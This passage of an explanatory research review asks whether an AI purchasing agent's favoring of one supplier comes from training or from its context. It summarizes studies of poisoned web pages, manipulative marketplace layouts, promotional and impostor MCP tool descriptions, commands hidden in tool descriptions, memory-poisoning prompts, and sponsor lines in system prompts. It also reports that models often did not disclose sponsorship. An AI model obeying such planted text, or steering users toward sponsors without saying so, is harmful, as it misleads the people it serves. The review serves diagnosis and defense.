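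The page appeared in 60.6% of Co-STORM runs, and the report named the invention in 50.6% of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs. STORM's reports named it in 37.1% of all runs, and OmniThink's in 21.7%. The models could not have learned to favor something that did not exist, so the whole effect came from the added words.

The effect was weaker in longer sources but did not disappear. When the researchers put about 130 words at the end of a full Reddit thread, the planted text made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved. Reports still named the invented item in 30% to 53% of the runs that included the thread. An invented roadside-assistance service got into reports far more easily than an invented cryptocurrency.

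All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is much weaker than current models. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial systems without posting false content on the live web. Exposure to such content probably varies a lot among commercial systems, since user-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research's.

A neutral mention can be enough to get a brand into an answer. Kriplani (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, took ordinary articles and reworded one sentence in each to mention an invented brand without promoting it. In the best condition, 62.7% of answers named the brand, although the questions did not. But naming a brand is a weaker effect than buying it, and invented subjects may be unusually easy to promote because nothing else on the web competes with them. Southern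 (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports on a live test in which four search tools quickly cited posts about a made-up concept but mostly did not do the same for posts on other topics.

Companies already sell this kind of placement. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, traced one network in China. They made up a company, ordered two promotional articles about it from a GEO vendor, and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three content platforms for the other clients these accounts promoted, and added any account that showed signs of coordination, such as copying titles from another account or posting about a client on the same day as several others. This gave them 1,985 accounts and 466,357 promotional articles to analyze.

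The researchers know that their own two articles were paid for, but they only inferred that the others were, based on titles, wording and account histories. A human checker agreed with their labels on 89% of a sample of 153 articles. The median account on Bilibili, the main platform studied, had nine followers, so the accounts clearly weren't relying on human followers.

In October 2026, the researchers put buyers' questions to nine AI assistants, including Baidu's Wenxin, ChatGPT and Gemini. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. The share rises to 7.2% if apparent copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client is included, though some of those pages are genuine coverage. Network accounts had written 18% of the pages that Wenxin cited and none of those that ChatGPT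 cited.

In a second set of 14 questions, answers named the network's client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. These figures don't show how much the placements helped, because some clients also had independent coverage, and clients with more placements were not named more often. Tang and colleagues describe their results as associations, so the evidence that planted text causes a preference comes mainly from the controlled experiments. The field study shows that such text is common and that assistants read it.

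### When the layout serves the seller

A marketplace can steer an agent without changing any facts about the products. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product for the user's request. Every marketplace has two versions with the same products, prices and features. One version is neutral, while the other uses eight sales techniques, including sponsored slots, biased ranking, low-stock warnings and costs that appear late, to promote a randomly chosen set of products that never includes the best one.

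Let R(E) be the share of runs in which the agent buys the best product in version E, and let E₀ be the neutral version. The measure of harm is

Δ = R(E₀) − R(E).

Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the version that promoted certain products, a drop (Δ) of 61.3 points. A trained preference for certain products cannot explain the drop, because the researchers chose the promoted products at random and the products were the same in both versions.

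Sponsored placement was the strongest single technique. GPT-5.6 Sol, at low reasoning effort, always bought the best product in the neutral version of the general store, but did so in only 63.3% of runs with sponsored placement. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, it looked at the product in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The slot had produced an 80% purchase rate, which looks like a strong preference for the product in a purchase record.

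More reasoning can help an agent resist these techniques, but it doesn't always. With all eight in use, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. But in a store with over 2,000 products, the high-effort model's rate fell from 90% in the neutral version to 0 of 50 runs. In all 50, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results.

Li and colleagues also found that Δ ranged from 37.2 to 78.9 points among the five model families, which complicates the four-cell comparison. If the most easily steered model is the suspect and the least easily steered is the reference, subtracting one effect from the other leaves about 42 points. That remainder resembles a preference that needs both the model and the context, although nobody trained either model to favor the promoted products. A large remainder can therefore mean that the suspect model is easier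 to sway in general. Moving another product into the slot would help distinguish the two explanations, since a layout effect stays with the slot and a trained preference should follow the product's name.

### Why it can look like training

In the simulated attacks on deep-research agents, the effect vanished whenever the altered page was missing. On the live web, it fades more slowly. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers queried ten AI search platforms about 27 articles every day for 15 days and deleted all the articles on day 11. Citations fell, but ByteDance's assistant Doubao still cited deleted articles through day 15, and several other platforms continued to cite them at a low rate, probably from cached pages or outdated indexes. If a company had supplier C's promotional page taken down, repeated its test the next day and still saw the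 preference, it might wrongly conclude that the preference was in the weights.

Deleting one page may also change little because a campaign publishes many. In the Chinese network, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming one bicycle brand between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of the articles ranked the brand as the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

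A preference that appears across many differently worded questions may still come from web pages, because one Reddit thread can turn up for a whole family of questions, and the network's articles often had titles that matched what buyers ask. Agreement between assistants is no better evidence that a preference was trained in, since they can draw on the same material. Gemini also repeated the bicycle hierarchy, citing an article from the network, and most of the assistants reached the network's material through copies on other sites. Google's AI Overviews, however, ranked a rival first and attributed the client's top ranking to commercial promotion.

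Persistence can mislead in the same way, because an agent may keep finding similar pages. Among the network's lesser-known clients with at least 50 articles, the median length of a client's longest campaign was 196 days. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) reports that, in a repeat test of restaurant, café and bar recommendations on four AI engines, answers given two weeks apart differed about as much as answers to the same question within one period. An agent that recommends supplier C in both March and April may have found much the same pages both times.

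If agents from several developers all favor C, an implanted loyalty is less likely, because someone would have had to train it into each model separately. Ordinary brand familiarity could still explain the preference, since the developers may have trained on the same web text. To rule out the current web as the cause, the company would have to rerun its agent on saved pages with every copy of the campaign removed, including copies on sites that C does not own.

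## How do tool descriptions change which tool an agent calls?

Suppose each of the five paper suppliers offers the purchasing agent an ordering tool through MCP and writes that tool's description. Choosing a tool then means choosing a supplier. The agent usually has the tool descriptions in its context at every decision, whereas it reads a web page only if a search returns it.

### From a list of tools to a call

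Under the Model Context Protocol standard's *Tools* (2026), the application running the agent requests a list of tools from each connected server (a program that offers tools). Each entry has a name, a description and an input schema (the parameter list), and may also have annotations, such as a claim that the tool only reads data. The application puts this text into the model's context, and the model chooses a tool to call. If there are hundreds of tools, a search step often first narrows the list to those whose text best matches the request.

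The model doesn't see a tool's code. It can't verify the tool's description and generally accepts it, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025). Under the standard, applications should distrust annotations unless they trust the server, but the model still has to choose a tool by its name and description. The name doesn't prove who runs the tool, because different servers can use the same tool name, and even the same server name.

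A tool's position in the list also affects how often an agent calls it. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, and the model correctly called the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Under the MCP standard, servers should keep their tools in a fixed order so that applications can store the list. A tool near the top may therefore keep its advantage from run to run, which can look like a preference for the tool itself.

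Servers can also change their tool lists. If supplier C's share of orders jumps overnight, C may have edited a sentence in its description while the model stayed the same.

### Praise and claims of authority

Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to the description of one of two otherwise identical tools and tested each pair in both orders. When the added sentence praised the tool and urged the model to call it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. Praise alone had a weaker effect. GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited tool about four times as often as the original, and Qwen about three times as often.

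Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested praise that contained no instructions, numbers or claims about what the tool could do. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools, again shown in both orders. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

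Praise could even lead models to pick a tool that couldn't do the job, but only when the tool failed a numerical requirement. In one task, the file was 300 MB and the weaker tool accepted files of up to 5 MB. Across four such tasks, praise raised nano's picks of the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%. Mini faced two of these tasks, and its picks rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. A purchasing agent might similarly reject a supplier that doesn't deliver to its country but accept one whose maximum order is too small.

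A description can also claim an endorsement or approval that the tool doesn't have, and the effect varies by model. When Faghih and colleagues added a claim that Google had developed the tool, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited version in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5% (it sometimes called both). Qwen called the two about equally often. If a company tested GPT-4.1 for a trained loyalty and used Qwen as the reference, it could again mistake GPT-4.1's greater sensitivity to descriptions for a loyalty, this time to Google.

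*MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of "preference manipulation" through MCP, tested more realistic competition. The researchers put each of eight common servers, for tasks such as weather and web search, up against five rivals with the same function. An even split would give each server 16.7% of the picks. When a tool's description bluntly stated that it was the best, its server got 100% of the picks in almost all settings. The researchers then had a language model write subtler descriptions in four advertising styles. One, the authoritative style, presented the promotion as expert advice or a user recommendation.

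| Model | Average of four advertising styles | Authoritative style |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.8% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.8% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 22.5% |

The individual results behind these averages varied widely, and many were 0% or 100%. The researchers used only ten requests per server. With the emotional style, GPT-4o always picked the promoted time server and never picked the promoted web search server. The wording clearly matters, but the average is a poor predictor of how a particular description will affect the agent's choice.

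Reading the descriptions may not reveal what caused an agent's choice of tool. Language models acting as judges flagged 37.5% of the blunt descriptions as suspicious, but they flagged at most 5% of the subtler advertising, which is less than the 10% they flagged of the unedited originals.

An agent may also prefer a tool because of how its rivals are described. In another test with eight time servers, six had promotional names or descriptions and two had plain ones. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plain tool every time, citing it as the most straightforward. So if supplier C has the only plain description in the list, the agent may favor C because the other four descriptions are promotional. Editing C's description wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

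### Copied names

A provider can also make its tool look like someone else's. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) measured how often this diverts a call, a failure they call provider misbinding. They connected each of five models to a legitimate server with a tool for fetching datasets, and to a second server whose tool they varied. The second tool's name either matched the legitimate tool's or was unrelated, its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to add claims of approval and security, and its schema either accepted the parameters the task needed or did not. Each model handled ten versions of the request five times in each of the 12 combinations.

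The table shows how often the model called the wrong provider's tool in six of the combinations:

| What matched the legitimate tool | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name and schema | 12% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 28% |
| Description and schema | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
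| Name, description and schema | 100% | 6% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Schema, with claims of authority added to the description | 4% | 0% | 42% | 20% | 50% |

A copied name had almost no effect alone, but it was very effective when combined with a copied description and a suitable schema. Claude was the exception, asking the user for clarification in 94% of the runs where all three matched. Half the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, yet three models still called the wrong tool every time.

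These results make it hard to attribute the effect to one part of the tool's definition. With GPT-5.4, replacing either the copied name or the schema would lower the rate from 100% to 0%, and replacing the description would lower it to 12%. These drops add up to 288 percentage points, though the rate could fall by only 100. The effect depended on all three parts, so testing them one at a time makes each look like nearly the whole cause.

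The copying alone doesn't explain the 100% rates. If two tools look the same, a model with no preference should call each about half the time. Something else must have led the model to call the same one every time, perhaps the order of the list or a small difference between the schemas.

A copied name can mislead the company as well as the agent, because if the company's logs record only tool names, calls to an impostor will count as calls to the real supplier. Anbiaee and colleagues identified the provider by recording which server received each call, and anyone measuring how often agents choose a tool needs to do the same.

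A false name can also influence an agent because of what its model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a malicious server that is labeled as the official PayPal server and competes with the real one. An agent might choose it because the model learned to trust PayPal in training and the name in its context falsely links the server to PayPal. Training and input then both contribute to the choice, although nobody trained the model to favor the malicious server.

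### Commands inside a description

Some tool descriptions contain instructions for the model. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs disclosed "tool poisoning", in which the model reads such instructions but the user doesn't see them (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MCPXKIT*). In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a tool is described as a security check that the agent must run after every other tool. The agent may then call this tool constantly without considering it better than any other.

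Such a command can also affect the choice between other tools. The model reads every description in its list, including those of tools it never calls. The description of an unused calendar tool could contain an instruction to order paper from supplier C. The call log would show many calls to C and none to the calendar tool, so to find the cause, the company has to save the full list of descriptions along with the calls.

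### Descriptions and training in one benchmark

The experiments described so far changed the text but not the model's weights. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested both text and training as explanations for the same kind of choice. They took real tools from the online marketplace RapidAPI and formed ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. For each group, they had GPT-4 write 100 requests that all five tools could handle, and checked by hand for requests that favored one provider. Each model handled every request five times, with the list rotated so that each tool came first once.

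Their measure is the distance between the model's choices and an even split. If the model picks tool i in a share Pᵢ of the runs, and there are K tools, the bias is

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|, summed over all K tools.

This is the share of picks that would have to move to other tools to make the split even. With five tools, it ranges from 0 for an even split to 0.8 for an agent that always picks the same one. The purchasing agent, which picks C 70% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time, would score ½ × (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. An agent that picked at random would score about 0.04 over 500 runs by chance.

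Seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 on average across the groups, including DeepSeek, which the researchers reran after a silent update changed it between runs. The same formula applied to list positions gave scores from 0.17 to 0.50. The models relied more on position when no tool in the group stood out. Five of the seven tended to favor the same tools, possibly because they responded alike to the same descriptions or had learned similar things in training.

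Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for features of the 50 tools that predicted the choices. The best predictor was how close a description was in meaning to the requests, but seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation. The number of promotional words predicted little. This is consistent with the experiments on praise, which changed one thing between otherwise matched tools. Ordinary listings differ in many ways at once, so 50 may be too few to show the effect of any one difference.

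They then changed the text and measured how far the choices moved, using the same distance but between the shares before and after the change. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average shifts were:

- 0.450 after scrambling every tool's description and parameter text
- 0.419 after scrambling only the description of the most popular tool in each group
- 0.338 after exchanging the descriptions of the most and least popular tools

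Scrambling both the names and the descriptions produced the largest shift in tool choice. Scrambling names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. GPT-3.5 also responded more to changes in descriptions than in names, though its choices shifted less overall.

Swapping two tools' descriptions is the most informative of these tests because the tools keep their names. In one group, the two tools' shares of calls reversed, as they should if the preference follows the description. In another, the least popular tool gained a little, but the shares of tools outside the swap also changed. In a third, the shares barely changed. The descriptions therefore explained most of the preference for some tools and very little of it for others.

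Scrambling the text also didn't make the choices more even. Gemini's bias averaged 0.365 with the original text and about 0.42 with the descriptions and parameter text scrambled, because it concentrated its picks on different tools. Blankenstein and colleagues suspect the model has leanings that don't correspond to any sensible rule. This doesn't prove that training created a preference for a particular tool, because the random strings still differed from one another and the model may have settled on one arbitrarily.

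To test the effect of training, the researchers chose a tool that Qwen3-8B almost never picked, a language-identification tool from API-Ninjas. They had another model write blog posts, how-to guides, release notes and similar documents that repeatedly mentioned the tool and its description. They then continued Qwen's pretraining on about 3.5 million tokens of this text. The training involved no tool calls and no reward for choosing the tool. Afterwards, they gave the model the same choices as before, with the same requests, descriptions and settings.

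| Stage of the extra training | Target tool's share of 500 runs |
|---|---|
| Before | 0.6% |
| After one third | 12.2% |
| After two thirds | 12.2% |
| At the end | 12.8% |

The descriptions stayed the same, so the 12.2-point difference comes from the change in weights. Training on text about the tool was enough to make the model choose it more often. But the tool was almost unused before training, and its share afterward was still below the 20% that an even split would give. The share hardly rose after the first third of training, which suggests that more of the same text would not have raised it to 70%.

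The experiment covers one tool and one small model. The researchers compared the trained model with its starting point, not with a copy trained on a similar amount of unrelated text, so some of the rise could come from further training in general. They also didn't test the trained model with the descriptions swapped, so we can't tell whether it learned to favor the tool's name or the wording of its description. Of the four cells in the comparison from the start, this experiment covers the two that test the models in the original context, but not the two that test them in a neutral one.

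Neither the tool descriptions nor the extra training explains all of the bias. Changing descriptions had inconsistent effects and left the choices uneven, while extra training moved the target tool only part of the way to an even share. The two effects can't be added together, because the researchers tested the description changes on Gemini and GPT-3.5 and the training on Qwen. They suggest studying whether the later stage of training on human preferences is another cause, since it may have taught models to favor certain writing styles.

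The researchers also tried a fix that doesn't depend on knowing the cause. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, listed the tools that could handle the request, and the software picked one of them at random. This cut the average of the tool and position scores from 0.380 to 0.094. The smaller model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice makes sense when the tools are equivalent. It would still give a share of the calls to any tool that convincingly passed as suitable, and it would ignore real differences in price or quality.

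### Ads in the results

After an agent calls a tool, the result can influence what the agent does next. A product-search tool, for example, might put a paid listing for supplier C at the top of its results. For *Ads for Agents* (2026), Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 addresses of possible MCP servers, found 101,363 that answered without a login, and called tools that appeared only to read data.

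The researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 of the open servers, or 0.57%. The descriptions or other metadata of 495 servers contained sponsored or affiliate content, and 226 servers returned ads in their results; some did both. These figures are a lower bound because the researchers couldn't inspect the 159,724 servers that required credentials and sent each tool only a few requests.

Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had no label, named advertiser, reason for selection, statement of the commercial relationship or separation from ordinary results. The lack of labels probably affects the agent's choice. In an exploratory test by Wang, adding a "Sponsored" label to a tool's listing lowered its share by 26 to 34 points in four of five models.

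After removing duplicates, Pouryousef and colleagues tried to trace the source of 5,163 ads. Server operators had inserted 54.4% of them, other services or third-party content accounted for 4.0%, and the source of the remaining 41.7% was unknown. Operators therefore inserted about 93% of the ads with a known source, though their ads are also the easiest to trace. A company that finds supplier C favored in a tool's results should ask the tool's operator before looking for an outside advertising network.

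The study found that many servers adapt their ads to the request. The researchers sent repeated and altered queries to 171 tools and measured the overlap between two responses as the number of ads they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.94 when they repeated a query. It fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic, and by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the user's intent, usually by asking to buy the item. The study didn't measure whether agents bought what the ads promoted.

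An agent connected to such a tool might favor supplier C only when the user wants to buy something. That would look like a trained loyalty triggered by purchase intent, even though the server had just returned different ads. Calling the tool again with a reference model might not reveal the cause, since the server could return different ads the second time. The company would have to save the original results and give them to both models.

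## How can injected instructions and stored memories look like a lasting preference?

A web page or tool description affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context. But the agent may copy some of that text into stored memory that later sessions load, and the company running the agent can add its own text to every session. An agent that has favored supplier C for weeks may therefore have no trained preference for C.

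### Obeying and weighing

An injected instruction is a command that someone places in content the agent reads, and that the agent follows as if it came from its user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that site owners, contributors and attackers can all embed such commands in web pages. Unlike the command "Order all paper from supplier C", the sentence about C's industry award gives the agent a reason to choose C, which the agent weighs against price and delivery time.

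If a rival halves its price, the award should lose most of its influence on the agent's choice, but an agent obeying the command would keep buying from C. Obedience can therefore look like the stronger preference in purchase records. Real text often combines persuasion with commands, as in the tool descriptions that praised a tool and urged the model to call it whenever possible.

### How text outlives its page

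Most agents that work over long periods keep notes from earlier sessions in a memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways for outside text to get into it:

- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the agent decides that a claim on the page qualifies.
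- The conversation gets too long or ends, and the agent summarizes it into memory, including the claim.
- The agent saves the steps of a finished task as a reusable procedure, and one of the steps came from the page.

Only the first of these routes needs a command. A false but plausible statement can enter memory by the second and then influence later sessions much as a command would.

Dash and colleagues tested this on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. They placed text in documents, emails, web pages and tool outputs, and checked the agent's memory after the task. They then opened a new session with a related request to see whether the stored text affected the response.

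| Planted text | Result | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | Agent stored it | 18% | 43% |
| | Stored entry affected the later session | 44% | 86% |
| Plausible false fact | Agent stored it | 8% | 65% |
| | Stored entry affected the later session | 6% | 42% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a planted text affects the later session. For a direct command, the chance is about 8% in OpenClaw and 37% in Hermes, and for a false fact it is about 0.5% and 27%. Both agents used the same model weights, so the difference comes from the software around the model, and comparing two agents is not the same as comparing two models. Hermes saves text more readily and copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool.

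Repeating a claim in the planted text also made it more likely to be stored. Hermes stored repeated claims in 85% of cases and OpenClaw in 45%, apparently because the model treats repetition as a sign of importance when it summarizes. A promotional campaign that repeats one slogan across hundreds of pages might get into memory this way without containing any commands.

Once the text is in memory, its origin is hard to see, and Dash and colleagues found no robust way to track it in current systems. If the entry reads "the user prefers supplier C", the agent may explain buying from C as following the user's wishes, and nothing on the pages it reads in that session will contradict that explanation.

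An instruction can also move into a startup file or a message to another agent. If the purchasing agent tells the company's budgeting agent that C is the approved supplier, clearing the purchasing agent's memory doesn't remove the budgeting agent's copy, and the budgeting agent may pass it back.

### The "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies already try to plant such memories. In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt promoted a service as "the universal lead platform for event planning", and the most aggressive prompts included a whole sales pitch.

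The text arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant that ignores commands in web pages, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires, could still obey it.

Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all real businesses, and free tools for making the buttons were available online.

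These figures count attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the entry, or whether any assistant's later recommendations changed. It showed a saved entry in a demonstration with a made-up website, and its story of an executive who commits millions to the wrong vendor is hypothetical. It also said the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, misreported the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies" and counted the harm as having happened.

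### What a planted memory does later

Controlled experiments supply some of what Microsoft did not measure. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories about a user through documents, one of their examples being that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. They treat an attack as three events that must all happen:

P(effect) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved).

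They measured each step separately on six models. In the later conversations, the document was gone and only the memory could carry its influence.

The success rate of the first step depended heavily on the model and the wording. When the models managed their own memory, a planted text that the researchers had optimized led GPT-5.5 to store a false preference or belief in 99.8% of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. A cruder version, a fake user review added to the document, succeeded in under 5% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude, but in 62% to 79% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant.

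For the second step, the researchers had a separate model choose which memories to load. It loaded the planted memory in 90% to 95% of conversations on a related topic and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. Once loaded, the memory influenced 42% to 85% of the related conversations, depending on the model, and at most 6% of the unrelated ones. With all three steps combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations.

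This pattern closely resembles a trained loyalty with a narrow trigger. The agent behaves normally until someone asks about drinks, then favors one brand, session after session, with nothing on the current pages to explain it. Comparing the agent with a reference model that lacks the memory would make the preference look even more like a trained one, because the reference would show no preference and the difference would appear to come from the weights.

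Waiting doesn't reliably weaken the effect of a planted rule. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested planted rules after up to five unrelated interactions and found no general decline in their effect. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted entries reached later tasks in all five memory systems it tested, but much more often in some than in others.

### Sponsors in the system prompt

An operator, meaning the company that deploys an agent, can add a line to the system prompt to make the agent favor a sponsor. The system prompt applies to every session, so the operator doesn't need to plant a memory.

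In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant, with a system prompt suggesting, but not requiring, that they favor certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%.

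The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each run, so a trained preference for a particular airline can't explain these rates. The rates differ between models because an operator's suggestion influences some models more than others. A company comparing Grok with Claude under the same hidden prompt could again mistake greater sensitivity to the prompt for a trained preference for the sponsor.

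A sponsor line can also produce a preference that appears more often for some users than for others. Gemini 3 Pro recommended the sponsored flight to 74% of users whose requests suggested they were well off and to 27% of those who seemed poorer. Both groups had the same system prompt, and the answers often gave no hint of it. In a related test, GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 did not in 98%.

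Users are poor at noticing this steering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias. A lack of user complaints is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no sponsor.

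Still, one request from the user can override a sponsor's influence, even if that influence is present in every session. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on the OpenAI models.

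### Where an influence can be stored

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) classifies the places in an agent system where hidden behavior can persist and describes what it takes to reset each one. The table adapts that analysis to preferences and adds the search index.

| Where the influence is | How long it lasts | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
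| Weights | As long as the model is in use, and possibly through later tuning | Replacing the model with a clean one, or retraining that removes the preference |
| System prompt | Until the operator edits it | Removing the line |
| Startup files, add-ons and saved procedures | Across restarts | Restoring them from a trusted copy |
| Memory | Until someone deletes the entry; shared memory can spread it to other agents | Deleting the entry and any copies, or rebuilding the memory from trusted records |
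| Search index or page cache | Often for days after the page is gone, and longer if copies remain online | Refreshing the index after every copy is gone |
| Single message | Until the session's context ends | Starting a new session, if the agent saved nothing |

Replacing the model removes only the cause in the first row. A new model that loads the same memory may also favor C, which could convince the company that both models had the same training flaw.

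A preference that returns in a new session can't come from a single message that the agent never saved. Every other cause in the table remains possible, so persistence alone is not evidence of training.

### Starting from a clean session

The first control is a fresh account with an empty memory and a system prompt that the company knows in full. The company should also remove startup files and saved procedures. It should then repeat the paper order 100 times, resetting the memory after each run so that memories from one run don't affect the next.

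People can easily forget this step. The software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to guess where he had taken a photograph, then realized that it could get his location from his earlier chats. He had to run the experiment again.

If C's share falls from 70% to about 20% in the clean sessions, the preference depended on something in the stored material or the old system prompt. The company can restore the pieces one at a time to find out which. It should restore the memory as a whole before testing single entries, because entries can affect one another. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that a Llama model with enough correct records in its memory completely resisted a planted one. A suspect entry tested alone could therefore seem to have more influence than it had in use.

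The clean and original sessions should also run at about the same time and on the same model version. Wu and colleagues' results implied that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in about 71% of runs, but Maier and colleagues found that it did so in 45%. They suspect that the name "GPT-4o" had come to refer to a different version.

If C's share stays near 70%, the weights become a more likely explanation, but the agent may still be reading the same tool descriptions and web pages. Even a new account may get previously fetched pages, since *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that AI search agents share them across accounts. The provider may also add system messages that the company can't see, particularly in a consumer app. The company has more control over the prompt if it runs the model through a developer interface or on its own machines.

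The model may still have a trained loyalty after a fall to 20%, because the clean session may have removed a trigger stored in memory. To check, the company can give a reference model the old memory and system prompt, using the same agent software. If the reference model also picks C about 70% of the time, the stored text is enough to explain the preference. Otherwise, the suspect model may have a trained loyalty that the memory triggers, or it may just follow stored notes more readily. To help tell these apart, the company can replace C's name in the notes with a rival's. A model that merely follows its notes should switch to the rival.

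## How can one decision be traced to one source in the agent's context?

A company can use clean sessions to find out whether stored material keeps its agent buying from supplier C, but not which page, note or sentence led to a particular order. Context attribution is meant to identify that source by measuring how much each part of the context contributed to one output. A source can be a whole page, a tool result, a stored note or a single sentence.

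### Removing one source at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. It deletes one source, keeps everything else, and measures how far the probability of the agent's original choice falls:

score of source i = P(choice | full context) − P(choice | context without i).

If deleting the sentence about an industry award lowers the probability of buying from C from 0.70 to 0.20, the sentence scores 0.50. A negative score means the source made buying from C less likely. Papers often use the difference in log probabilities instead, which here is log 0.70 − log 0.20, or about 1.25.

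A company that runs the model on its own machines can read the probability of a recorded answer directly, which takes one pass through the model per deletion. If a commercial provider hides these probabilities, the company has to repeat the task and count how often the answer appears, which is too imprecise for small effects. When the answer appears in nearly 80% of runs both with and without the deleted text, the difference between two batches of 100 runs has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a true score of 0.02 would be indistinguishable from random variation.

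The company also has to decide which part of the output to score. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term context attribution, scores a chosen statement given everything the model wrote before it. An agent may write out its reasoning before it places an order. If it has already settled on C in that reasoning, it will almost certainly name C in the order whichever page is missing, so every page scores close to zero. It makes more sense to score the passage where the agent first settles on C.

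### Fitting a model to random removals

Leave-one-out needs a separate pass for every source, which gets expensive when the sources are the sentences of a dozen web pages. ContextCite uses fewer passes by deleting many sources at once:

1. Delete a random selection of sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Compute p, the probability that the model would still give its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight-line formula suits them better.
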